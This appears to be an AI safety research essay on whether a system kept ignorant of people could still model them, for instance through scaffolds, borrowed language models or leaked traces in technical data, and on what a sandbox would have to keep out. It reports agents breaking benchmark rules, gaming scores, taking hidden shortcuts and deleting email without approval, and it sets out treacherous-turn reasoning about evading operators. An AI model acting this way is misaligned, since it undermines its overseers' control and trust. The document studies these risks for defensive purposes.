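Self-play is much less reliable when the players must cooperate. For example, two cooks in a narrow ring-shaped kitchen must both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise to avoid colliding. Either direction works equally well. Copies of one program will settle on a direction during training and then depend on it. A human partner may go the other way, and the program could not have learned from the rules of the kitchen which way people prefer.

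Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and others tested this in 2019 with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks prepare and serve soup for a shared score. They trained some agents by self-play and others with a model that imitated recorded human players. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. The agents trained with the human model were better partners for people, even though that model was crude and built from a small number of games.

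Later work weakens the conclusion that such agents need human data. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained many *Overcooked* agents from different random starting points and saved early, less skilled versions of each. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. With human partners, this agent scored higher than both an ordinary self-play agent and one trained with a model that imitates people, and people preferred playing with it.

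Strouse and colleagues' agent had learned to adapt to many kinds of partner, and the human players were similar enough to those partners for it to adapt to them too. A restricted system could use the same method wherever it had a simulation of the task. But a kitchen game allows only a few actions, so a varied set of artificial partners can cover much of what people do in it. It is hard to see how partners trained from random starting points could cover the range of ways a safety team might respond to an unusual request.

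In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to control a map of Europe and submit their orders at the same time, so success depends on temporary alliances. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent called DORA without any human games. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, but in the seven-player version, without messages between players, it learned a style incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. Each style worked when the other players shared it, so DORA could not learn which one people used by playing against itself.

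The following year, Bakhtin and colleagues combined self-play with imitation of people. If *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a human player would choose action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the score the agent expects from it, the agent chooses *a* with a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*).

A large *λ* keeps the agent's choices close to people's, and a small one lets it depart from them to get a higher score. Suppose people choose one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, but the second is worth one point more. With *λ* = 1, the agent chooses the second action about 23 per cent of the time, and with *λ* = 0.25, about 86 per cent.

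Two agents built this way entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people and averaged higher scores than anyone else who played more than two games. Cicero, Meta's later agent for the version of the game in which players exchange messages, relied even more on human data because it had to negotiate in ordinary language. It learned from more than 40,000 games that included players' conversations, and it scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

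### What game theory predicts about real people

Game theory can predict what people will do well when the rules leave them few choices. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated a market whose traders made random bids and offers but could not trade at a loss. The market still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. A system could therefore predict roughly how some auctions will turn out without knowing how the bidders think.

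The theory does worse when people care about something the stated payoffs leave out. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. If both players care only about money, the second should accept any positive offer, so the first should offer almost nothing. In experiments, people commonly offer 40 or 50 per cent, and they reject offers below 20 per cent about half the time. A system could add a dislike of unfairness to its theory, but it would need evidence about people to know that they dislike it, and how much.

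People also reason through fewer steps than the theory assumes. Suppose everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the average were 50, the best guess would be about 33, but if everyone worked that out, the best guess would be about 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to the equilibrium of zero, yet the average guess in a first round is usually between about 20 and 40. LeGris and colleagues found a similar tendency in both people and language models, whose mistakes often followed simpler rules than the correct one. A restricted system might infer that limited reasoners stop early, but it would have to observe people to learn how many steps they take.

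Sometimes the theory gives no answer. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a stranger's answer, 36 of 42 said heads. Matching on heads and matching on tails are equally good equilibria. People succeed because they share an idea of which answer is more obvious, and a system without information about people would have no reason to expect heads.

Decision theory has a similar gap. It describes how an agent with given aims and beliefs should choose, but doesn't supply the aims and beliefs. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that even with complete records of someone's behaviour, an observer can't separate what the person wants from how badly they pursue it without making further assumptions. A chess player who keeps losing might be playing poorly or trying to lose. Knowing which hardly matters for predicting the next game,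 but matters a great deal for predicting how the player would respond to an offer of lessons.

### Could reasoning about agents in general be enough?

After Garrabrant and Shah's 2021 conversation, a listener asked whether a ban on AI systems thinking about people would also cover decision theory. A system might reason about agents in general without knowing that its operators are human, and then attack whoever was running its sandbox. Garrabrant thought reasoning about agents was already worrying, though less so than reasoning about people. Shah thought developers who wanted to prevent a treacherous turn should probably forbid both.

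The worry is partly right. A system could work out from very general premises that whoever runs it has aims, can shut it down, and probably will if they see it act against those aims. If the system's own aims conflicted with theirs, it would have reason to behave well until it could no longer be shut down. This is the basic logic of a treacherous turn, and it involves no human psychology.

To carry out the plan, the system would also need to know what its operators check, how quickly they respond and what they would find suspicious. It could learn some of this from the computer, for example by seeing which files a monitoring program reads. But unlike a chess player, who can work out every legal move from the rules, the system would have no complete list of what its operators might do. They could disconnect a cable, call a colleague or set up a fake opportunity to see whether the system takes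 it, and the system could not prepare for a response it had never thought of.

How much this ignorance matters depends on the plan. If a system could defeat the sandbox by purely technical means and put itself out of reach before anyone could react, its operators' beliefs would make little difference. The contest would be closer to chess. Shah argues that a STEM system could not succeed because it cannot predict its operators, but that inability would offer little protection in this case. If the system needed someone to approve a request or keep a secret, it would be relying on a partner whose habits it had never seen, like the self-play cook or DORA.

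A system without facts about people might use itself as a model of how an agent thinks. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this would mislead it. In their study, people and language models played rock-paper-scissors against the same opponents. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, won more often than people did, and the programs that best described their play tracked opponents in more detail. Programs found for language models predicted people significantly less well than the program found for people. These language models had learned from human writing, so a system trained only on technical material might resemble people even less.

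Developers would also find it hard to remove reasoning about agents from a system while keeping it useful for engineering. Computer security requires thinking about what an attacker will try, and a controller for several robots has to predict what each one will do. Garrabrant was unsure whether a system could do anything very powerful without such reasoning, and said many safety plans would be in serious trouble if it could not.

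## Could it borrow a model instead of building one?

A system that knew only about agents in general could get facts about people from a language model that already has them. Borrowing is the quickest way to get a model of people because another company has already paid for the data and training. The restricted system needs only a short program that sends a question to the second model and reads the answer. That model could be an open-weight one the system downloads or an online service.

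Even without further training, such a model contains a good deal of knowledge about people. Before anyone fine-tuned it on psychology experiments, Llama predicted people's choices in them almost as well as the psychologists' own models. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how well gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, could interpret people's messages. With no examples to learn from, it correctly identified 81 per cent of bank customers' requests from a list of 77 types, the star rating of 53 per cent of product reviews (random guessing would get 20 per cent), and the emotion in 42 per cent of short comments. These tests were easier than predicting how someone will react, because the people had already written down what they wanted or felt.

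A borrowed language model can also make predictions that the coating designer's formula can't, such as how engineers would respond to a request for more computing power. But those predictions will be about engineers in general unless the scaffold also supplies information about these particular engineers.

### A scaffold around a borrowed model

Suppose the coating designer has to ask its operators for more computing time. A scaffold for predicting their reply needs a planner, a store of notes, a call to a second model and a check on the answer.

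The planner is the restricted system itself. It writes several versions of the request, decides what it needs to know about each, and sends the questions on. This takes little knowledge of the subject. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 300 very hard exam questions and let it call on larger models. It turned to GPT-5 in 73 per cent of cases. The paper counts this as a fault because the model had been asked to keep costs down, but a restricted system would only need to pass on its questions about people in the same way.

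*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a planner that writes three lists: which model to ask at each step, what to ask it, and which earlier answers to show it. The researchers identified the models only by number so that the planner would try them all and not favour a familiar name. A restricted system could run similar trials and discover that one of the models it can call is good at questions about people.

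The notes are ordinary files. The second model usually starts each exchange with no memory of the last, so the scaffold has to supply the background every time. Here that would include earlier requests, the operators' replies and any reasons they gave. If the record is long, the scaffold can keep a short index and fetch only the relevant entries, as *TrainExplorer* does with its library of research papers.

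Calling the second model takes a few lines of code. For each version of the request, the program puts the notes and that version into a prompt, asks for the probability that the operators will agree, and reads the number. The planner then picks the version with the highest probability, as the coating designer did with its candidates, and sends it, even though the restricted system itself has learned nothing about persuasion.

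The check compares the second model's predictions with decisions the system already knows. Suppose the operators approved 60 per cent of 200 earlier requests. A program that always predicted approval would be right 60 per cent of the time. If the second model is right 80 per cent of the time, the standard error of that figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so a 20-point lead is very unlikely to be luck.

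A system that has never made such a request has no earlier cases to test on. It could check whether several models agree, but models with similar training tend to fail on the same things. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, tested 30 agents from one model family on 55 tasks, and most agents failed on 23 of them.

### What a scaffold can and cannot add

A scaffold organises the abilities of the models inside it and can pass them knowledge from files or from one another, but it doesn't create knowledge itself.

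The scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score. Rank and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 Codex Max on PostTrainBench in two scaffolds. It scored 19.7 in Codex CLI, which OpenAI makes for its own models. In OpenCode, which works with many companies' models, it scored 7.7, barely above the 7.5 that the benchmark's base models score without post-training. The OpenCode figure comes from a single run, but the gap is several times the usual variation between runs in Codex CLI. An unsuitable scaffold can therefore hide nearly all of a model's skill at a task.

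However, a good scaffold doesn't make up for a weak model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, Qwen3 Max scored 7.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1. Opus 4.5 did just as well in OpenCode, scoring 17.3, so some models depend much less on the scaffold than others.

Lee and colleagues' results help show when a scaffold can supply missing knowledge. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b labelled examples and searched for the best program to store, choose and present them. On matching descriptions of court cases to 215 criminal charges, the model's accuracy rose from 7 per cent without examples to 45 per cent. On predicting which chemicals would produce a given molecule, it rose only from 12 to 14 per cent. The model could already understand the facts of the court cases, and the examples probably showed it which charges go with which facts. The chemistry examples may have been little use because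 the model could not work out the reactions. On the tests with bank customers, reviews and emotions, the scaffold added only 2 to 7 points, so most of that ability came from the model.

If a scaffold contains only copies of the restricted system, and its files contain nothing about people, rearranging the copies will not produce a model of people. Adding a model that has learned from human writing changes this, because models with different limits can do more together than any of them can alone.

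The quality of the borrowed model still matters. *CHART* (2026) ran the same automated search for scaffolds around versions of a model with different amounts of training. On two measures, the most-trained version with its best scaffold scored 10.0 and 12.6 points higher than the original with its best scaffold. A restricted system with access only to a poor model of people probably couldn't make up the difference with a better scaffold.

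### Agents that write scaffolds

AI agents can already improve scaffolds, including their own. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The agent read the logs of its past attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The researchers tested each new version and archived those that could still edit code. Any archived version could become the starting point for another. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. On a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

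Zhang and colleagues never retrained the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gains on the software problems came from features such as more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and had a model pick the best solution. With the same scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5 per cent of the problems, but OpenAI's o3-mini solved only 33 per cent. The researchers accept that the underlying model limits what their system can do.

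One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks. By early 2026, Lee and colleagues could finish a search in a few hours. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code, scores and full logs of every earlier attempt and had it rewrite the scaffold around another model. Its best scaffold for legal, chemical and medical classification tests averaged 48.6 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent for the best human-designed one. Another scaffold raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search.

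They also tried Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The new scaffolds solved 76.4 per cent with Opus 4.6 and 37.6 per cent with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, beating nearly all the hand-built ones. But the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, so some of this gain may not carry over to other work.

Most of the improvement came from the detailed logs. On the classification tests, the median scaffold scored 50.0 when Opus 4.6 could read the logs and 34.6 when it had only the earlier code and scores. Adding written summaries to the code and scores raised the median only to 34.9. Finding a fault by reading logs is ordinary debugging, which a restricted coding system would probably do well.

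An agent does not always need a separate search to improve its scaffold. Live-SWE-Agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), adds tools to its own scaffold while it works on a task. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) uses an agent to edit another agent's tools and instructions so that a smaller model can do the work. This approach could help a system with too little computing power to run a large borrowed model.

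None of these methods changes the underlying model's parameters, so inspecting the parameters alone would miss the improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez argues that audits should therefore also track changes to the scaffold, but has not run the experiment that would test this.

Building a whole agent from a description is much harder than improving one against a clear score. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build ten agents for jobs such as web research and translating scientific papers. Each builder got a written description and two example cases, and the researchers tested the finished agent on six new cases. The best builder averaged 19.1 out of 100. Eleven of the finished agents scored at least 90 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One of the eleven contained code written specifically for its two examples.

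These jobs are much larger than asking a second model questions, and the builders did not include the strongest models now available. Still, the drop from 90 to 9.9 is a good reason to doubt that self-assembly would work the first time. A restricted system with records of only two decisions could easily build a predictor that fits both and fails on the third. With several hundred records, it could catch the failure beforehand by holding some back for testing, as the coating designer did.

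### When agents took the easier route

An agent may borrow a finished model when its own attempts keep failing, even if its instructions forbid it. In PostTrainBench, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, had to train the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and no other model. After repeated attempts produced garbage, it submitted the finished version that Alibaba had already trained. It wrote in a code comment, "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission". In an earlier trial with simpler instructions, a Claude agent also downloaded a finished model instead of training the base one.

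GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule. Some of the exams are graded with OpenAI's paid service, so the agents have a key to it, but they may use it only for grading. About two and a half hours into a run on the writing exam, Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the service and switched to public datasets. Over the next few hours, its training runs produced garbled text. It did not mention the rule again, and with about three hours left, it considered having the service write 200 to 500 examples and then ran a script to generate them.

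In another run, Claude had to prepare for a test of function calling and noticed that the finished Qwen3-1.7B was good at it. Claude then reread the user's instructions and concluded, "So I must use the BASE model."

Kimi K2.5 and Codex Max both broke the rules when the permitted method had failed several times and an easy alternative was available. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, similarly found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, where honest solutions were less practical. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that the loophole agents use most often is finding existing solutions on the internet. If a restricted system's own predictor kept failing, it might likewise download a better one.

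Agents on PostTrainBench rarely substituted a whole model, though. When Rank and colleagues tested more agents, they found 23 cases of suspected training on exam material but only one of using a forbidden model.

Rank and colleagues think Codex Max had probably lost the rule from its context, the text a model can take into account at one time. Its runs averaged nearly a million tokens, but its context holds only 400,000. When the context fills, a scaffold usually replaces earlier text with a summary, which can leave out instructions.

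Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the effect of such summaries on an agent that sorted email. The user asked it to suggest messages to delete but not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but in 30 of them it deleted messages without approval afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13, so the loss of the instruction explained much of the problem but not all.

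Summaries are especially likely to omit rules about what an agent must not do. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that in real coding sessions, summaries dropped 37 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6 per cent of those about what to build. An agent can often recover its goal by rereading its files, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation. An order not to consult models that understand people would be easy to lose this way.

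A scaffold can keep the rules in a separate list and add them back after every summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this and preserved more than 90 per cent of the rules, compared with an average of 17 per cent for ordinary summaries. But agents also break rules they remember. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, agents started cheating before the first summary. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. The agents took the shortcuts in 60 per cent of runs without a warning and 54 per cent of runs with one. Six of the seven agents showed that they had recognised the problem in most of the runs where they cheated. Blocking downloads and outside services would not depend on an agent remembering the rules or being willing to obey them.

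None of these episodes shows an agent trying to acquire knowledge of people. Kimi K2.5 and Codex Max were trying to raise an exam score before a deadline. Kimi K2.5 described the substitution in code that the judge could read, so it probably wasn't trying to hide it. Codex Max's log doesn't show whether it forgot the rule or ignored it, because an agent's written reasoning may leave out what affected its choice.

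## Would a system that does not understand people know what to build and how to use it?

Kimi K2.5 could submit Alibaba's finished model because it knew the model existed and would probably score well. It had learned this from human writing, as had every other agent in the experiments on training models and writing scaffolds. The strongest objection to self-assembly is that a system whose developers really had kept it ignorant of people might be an excellent engineer and still never build a useful model of them. It might not notice that it lacked such a model, and it might be unable to describe what it needed, tell a good model from a bad one, or act sensibly on the model's predictions.

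### Noticing, describing, judging and acting

The coating designer notices a gap because test results do not explain every decision, and it can notice this without suspecting that the missing variable is in somebody's mind. But ignorance of people does not always show up as an error in the data. For example, if the panel began to distrust the system and read its reports more closely, the log would not record the change.

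Rathi and Radford fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to separate medical word fragments from others. On models that had never trained on medicine, the probe worked almost as well as on ordinary ones, but it did badly on them when it had to separate neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think these models can tell familiar text from unfamiliar text despite having learned little about what the unfamiliar text contains. A restricted system might similarly detect that an email from its operators is unlike its training data but be unable to tell a complaint from a compliment.

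The researchers supplied the labels for the probe, so the result does not show that a model would use this information unprompted. But they found that a model could learn to use it. After they trained models to refuse medical questions, the one whose training data had medical fragments removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

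Describing the missing part is harder. In the run that Rank and colleagues published, when Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma to write code, it searched the web for a dataset by name. A restricted system might not know that anyone publishes records of people's choices. For the coating panel, it only needs to specify that the part takes a coating's data and returns "accepted" or "rejected", and the log has columns for both. To predict how operators will answer a request for more computing time, it would first have to consider that their trust or workload might matter.

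A bad description can also look like a good one. When asked medical questions, Rathi and Radford's filtered models used medical words, but their answers were almost always wrong. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A restricted system might likewise write a specification for a model of its operators that is fluent but wrong.

The coating designer can compare candidate predictors on held-out decisions, but this won't help it choose between two that do equally well. Suppose every familiar composition in the log also came with a long report. One predictor attributes acceptance to the composition and the other to the length of the report, and the system cannot tell from the log which is right. A person who knows engineers might have a hunch, but the system would need an experiment. Suppose the first predictor gives a familiar coating with a short report an 80 per cent chance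 of acceptance, and the second gives it 40 per cent. Out of 20 such submissions, the panel should accept about 16 if the first is right and about 8 if the second is. At 20 reviews a week, the experiment would take a week. The method is ordinary, but it requires a test that the system can repeat many times without the panel minding.

The formula's predictions are easy to act on, but advice about a conversation is harder. If a borrowed language model suggests reassuring the operators, the restricted system has to write something reassuring or have the borrowed model write it. The restricted system could also misapply accurate predictions. Suppose each of 40 requests has a 90 per cent chance of approval if sent on its own. If the system sent all 40 in one morning, those predictions might not hold, because each assumed a single request.

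The evidence from ordinary agents therefore applies only partly to a restricted system. A restricted system that codes as well as they do should be almost as good at debugging training runs and comparing scores, but it lacks the knowledge of people that they use to choose data, teachers and questions. Fitting a predictor to a log already on the disk takes mostly technical skill, while finding a suitable log or thinking of the right question to ask a borrowed model depends much more on knowing about people.

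### What technical material gives away

Developers may be unable to make a useful technical system that knows so little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant note in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even puzzles carry traces of their makers, and they point to work by Rohin Shah and others on using the state of the world to infer what people want. In one of that group's examples, a robot finds an unbroken vase in a room where someone has been walking about. The vase would probably be broken if the person did not mind breaking it, so the robot can infer that they do mind.

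Software contains a lot of indirect evidence about people. A program that asks for confirmation before deleting a file shows that people delete files by mistake. Undo buttons, spelling correction and limits on password attempts also reflect how people behave. Code comments can be more direct, such as a warning not to change a line because the auditors check it. Guides to interface design explain how long users will wait and which buttons they overlook.

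Public code repositories contain a record much like the coating panel's log. Contributors propose changes, reviewers comment on them, and the record shows which changes the reviewers accepted. Developers would be tempted to train a coding system on these records because they show what good code looks like, but they are also behavioural data about what technical reviewers approve.

A system could learn still more from the machine-learning literature. Papers on training with human feedback explain how to collect people's choices between two answers and fit a reward model to them. They also report that people often prefer longer answers. Dataset descriptions identify who supplied the judgements and how often those people disagreed. A system that had read this material would know that models of people exist, what they are called and how to train one, so it would have much less difficulty describing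 the part it lacks.

A model can also infer facts from scattered hints. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) warns that censoring explicit statements of a fact may leave enough implicit evidence for a model to infer it. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. But this model had already learned about Paris elsewhere and only had to infer from the distances which city was meant. A restricted system might infer that reviewers reject late reports more often, yet have no concept of irritation to explain why.

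Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe trying to train a language model only on text from before 1931. They used a classifier to remove later material, but the model still had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A document's date is much easier to check than whether it reveals something about how people behave.

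### What filtered models lose and how they regain it

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering a narrow subject out of pretraining data. Their strictest filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a biology blocklist, or 8.42 per cent of the total. The resulting models did no better than chance when they had to score each possible answer separately. They resisted long fine-tuning, but they could use the missing facts when a passage supplied them. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with the passage, none of the safeguards held, including extra ones added after pretraining. A system that could both train models and read files could do the same.

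Other filtered models recovered much sooner. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters on text with medical documents removed. After further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. When they interrupted pretraining every 50 steps with a step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents, it needed 2.09 million tokens to recover. Even that is less than a hundredth of the length of Psych-101.

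The two results conflict less than they appear to, because O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical writing, which probably improves as soon as the model learns the vocabulary and style. The amount of further training also matters. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, point out that O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens equalled only 0.055 per cent of their models' pretraining data.

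Marosi and Antal removed 97 per cent of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, then continued training it on unfiltered text. Before the extra training, 18 per cent of the Rust programs it wrote compiled, compared with 45 per cent for an unfiltered model. After extra training equal to 13 per cent of its training tokens, the figures were 37 and 41 per cent.

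Marosi and Antal's chess experiments show why a withheld skill can return easily. A player whose king is in check, meaning under attack, must respond. They trained models only on games in which no check occurred. At the first check of a new game, the legal reply these models ranked highest matched the player's actual move 65 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for ordinary models. The models had learned from other positions which moves are good.

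The models mainly lacked the rule that a player must reply to a check. In a related experiment, the model could read the replies to checks, but its training did not reward it for predicting them. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 per cent for an ordinary model. When training on the replies resumed, models learned the skill with a small fraction of the data that a new model needed. Learning a scrambled rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real one, so the earlier training had prepared the models for this skill in particular.

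A simple formula describes how much withholding the replies hurt. It multiplies the odds of a legal reply, meaning the probability of a legal move divided by that of an illegal one, by

(*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*).

Here *f* is the share of the skill's examples that the model still trains on, and *τ* measures what the rest of the data contributes. Late in training, *τ* was about 0.014. In a position where an ordinary model gives legal replies 99 per cent of the probability, a model trained on none of the examples would give them about 58 per cent, and one trained on 3 per cent of the examples about 81 per cent. Chess models that had kept 3 per cent of the examples also needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill once the rest were restored. If knowledge of people works similarly, the traces of it in code and manuals could matter far more than their share of the text suggests.

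As the models improved, *τ* fell, so filtered models dropped further behind ordinary ones, though they also needed less data to catch up. Among models that scored near the bottom on a withheld skill, the score predicted which of two would learn it with less data in only 53 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance. A restricted system could therefore fail every test of its knowledge of people and still need little data to learn about them.

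However, models did not always apply what they learned from narrow examples to other cases. Marosi and Antal trained one chess model on replies to checks by knights, which a player cannot block with another piece. The probability it assigned to legal replies rose from 57 to 90 per cent for knight checks, but fell from 39 to 35 per cent where blocking was the only legal reply. A system may learn equally narrow lessons from a log of decisions about coatings.

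### Does this apply to knowledge of people?

These filters removed subjects that were small compared with what remained. The model without Rust still had other programming languages, and the models without medicine still had biology. If developers removed human subject matter as thoroughly, a model would have much less to rebuild it from.

The model from Levine and colleagues gives some idea of what that might mean, because it is almost the opposite of a technically restricted system. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of human writing that contained essentially nothing about digital computers. The researchers showed such models some example Python functions and asked for new ones. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, the models succeeded only with one-line programs or small changes to an example. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, one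 wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did slightly better, but all were far behind models trained on the web. A few examples in a prompt teach much less than fine-tuning does, so these results probably understate what a restricted system could learn about people.

Real technical material is less pure than this, because it contains many traces. Studies of grammar give mixed evidence on whether a model can learn from traces alone. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data. The models still learned the construction from related ones. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports similar results for a wide range of constructions. But in another study described in *Under the Influence*, models learned to use invented words from direct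 examples but not from indirect ones. Technical text may contain many patterns related to a reviewer's impatience, but probably fewer related to how people react to discovering that someone has deceived them.

Some knowledge of people develops slowly even in models trained on all kinds of text. Psychologists test whether someone understands false beliefs with stories in which, for example, one character moves an object while another is away, then ask where the absent character will look for it. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that models beat chance on such stories only if they were large enough and had trained on enough text, and that the ability appeared relatively late in pretraining. It was also fragile, since writing that a character "thinks" something made models more likely to attribute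 a false belief even when the character's belief was true. The traces of people in technical text seem unlikely to produce this ability by themselves.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) suggests training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then comparing how well they reason about mental states. That experiment would bear on restricted systems far more directly than another study of biology.

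*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to filtering a broad subject out of training data. It tested whether models would choose a safe or a harmful action for an AI system. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data reduced harmful choices from 45 to 31 per cent. Keeping that discussion and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1 per cent of the training data, reduced them to 9 per cent. The experiment measured what models tended to choose and not what they knew, but the larger effect of the small, well-chosen addition is a reason to worry about even a small collection of material on how people behave.

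### When a score can replace understanding

A system may not need to understand people if it can measure how well it predicts them. In 2016, the bank Santander ran a Kaggle contest to predict which customers were dissatisfied. It disguised the names of hundreds of data columns, so competitors mostly had to guess what the numbers described. The best entries still did far better than chance.

Predictors can also find patterns that experts have missed. Oh and Gobet describe a 2021 study in which researchers trained a neural network on about 13,000 choices between gambles. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. By reducing its prediction errors, it also rediscovered a curve from prospect theory, a well-known account of how people value gains and losses.

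Ordinary language models may not have a coherent understanding of people either. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple test of reasoning about minds but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also often did not fit the mental states it inferred from their actions. This weakens the objection that a system must understand people before it can predict them. It also shows that a good score on one task may not carry over to another.

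A log supplies only part of what a system would learn from wider reading. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared a protein model trained without viral sequences to an unfiltered one. The filtered model started 0.116 behind on viral proteins, measured by a rank correlation with a perfect score of 1. Fine-tuning both models on laboratory measurements that included viral proteins left a gap of 0.063. When the filtered model trained on the missing viral sequences before fine-tuning, no measurable gap remained. The laboratory measurements were like the coating panel's log, and the sequences were more like the human writing that a restricted system never read.

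Choosing the candidate with the highest prediction also tends to select one whose prediction is too high. Suppose 100,000 coatings all have the same true chance of acceptance, and the predictor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest predicted chance will then be about 22 points too high. Testing on old decisions would not reveal this, because nobody chose those cases for their high predictions. With coatings, the panel's next decisions would reveal the error.

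The system might not get that chance with a new plan. Suppose the coating designer considers asking the panel to let it send designs straight to the factory. A borrowed language model could estimate a 70 per cent chance that the panel will agree, but without earlier requests to test against, the restricted system could not score that estimate, and it would not understand people well enough to question it. It could try a smaller request first, but this might alert the panel, and the panel may react differently to a large request. The objection from ignorance is strongest here, because the plans that most need foresight are often ones that nobody has tried.

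### Which part is in charge?

A system that obtains a model of people can use it in different ways. The coating designer only consults its formula, so if it never thinks of flattering the panel, it cannot get the idea from the formula.

A borrowed language model can supply the knowledge of what to build and how to use it. Suppose the restricted system asks the model which of three requests is most likely to succeed, then asks for better wording, for other approaches, and finally for what to do next. By the last question, the borrowed model is supplying the plan and the restricted system is doing the engineering it requires. The change is gradual, and nobody has to intend it. A system that knows nothing about people has good reason to keep asking, because the borrowed model's suggestions will usually be better than its own.

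Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would only be consulted. It would form theories about the world and give probabilities for answers to questions, with no lasting goals and no awareness of its own situation. They accept that it could still acquire the properties of an agent, through deliberate modification or by accident. A scaffold could make the whole system pursue a goal, even though the predictor had none, by repeatedly querying the predictor for the action most likely to succeed and then carrying out that action.

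A predictor might also develop something like an agent inside itself, because predicting people means reproducing the results of their planning. Kumar and Garrabrant raise this possibility but think that modelling people increases the risk only slightly.

If the restricted system uses the borrowed human model only as a tool, its own ignorance still offers some protection, because it can rank only the plans it thinks of and will overlook many ways of influencing people. If the borrowed model directs the work, that protection is gone, and the combination resembles an ordinary language-model agent with a very good engineer at its disposal. This adds little danger if the restricted system is no more capable than the agents people already use. But the restriction was meant for systems that are far more capable, and with one of those the combination has both exceptional technical ability and a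 working knowledge of people.

The borrowed model would also bring its own tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the rate of harmful choices ranged from 9 to 51 per cent, depending on which documents the researchers added or removed. A well-trained assistant might refuse to help deceive the operators. A base model, which tends to predict people better, has had no training to refuse. A restricted system with its own aims would therefore have reason to keep the borrowed model as a tool, but often could not tell whether the model's advice served those aims.

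## What would a sandbox have to keep out?

A restricted system with access to a language model can get from it both knowledge of people and a plan for using that knowledge. A sandbox therefore has to keep out trained models as well as anything the system could use to make its own. Developers can consider withholding six things: model weights (the parameters of a trained model), human text and behavioural data, live contact with people, outside services, storage that outlasts a task, and computing power. Withholding weights and data gives the most protection, and capping computing power gives the least. A system that designs materials can work without most of these, but one that does machine-learning research needs nearly all of them.

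### Trained weights

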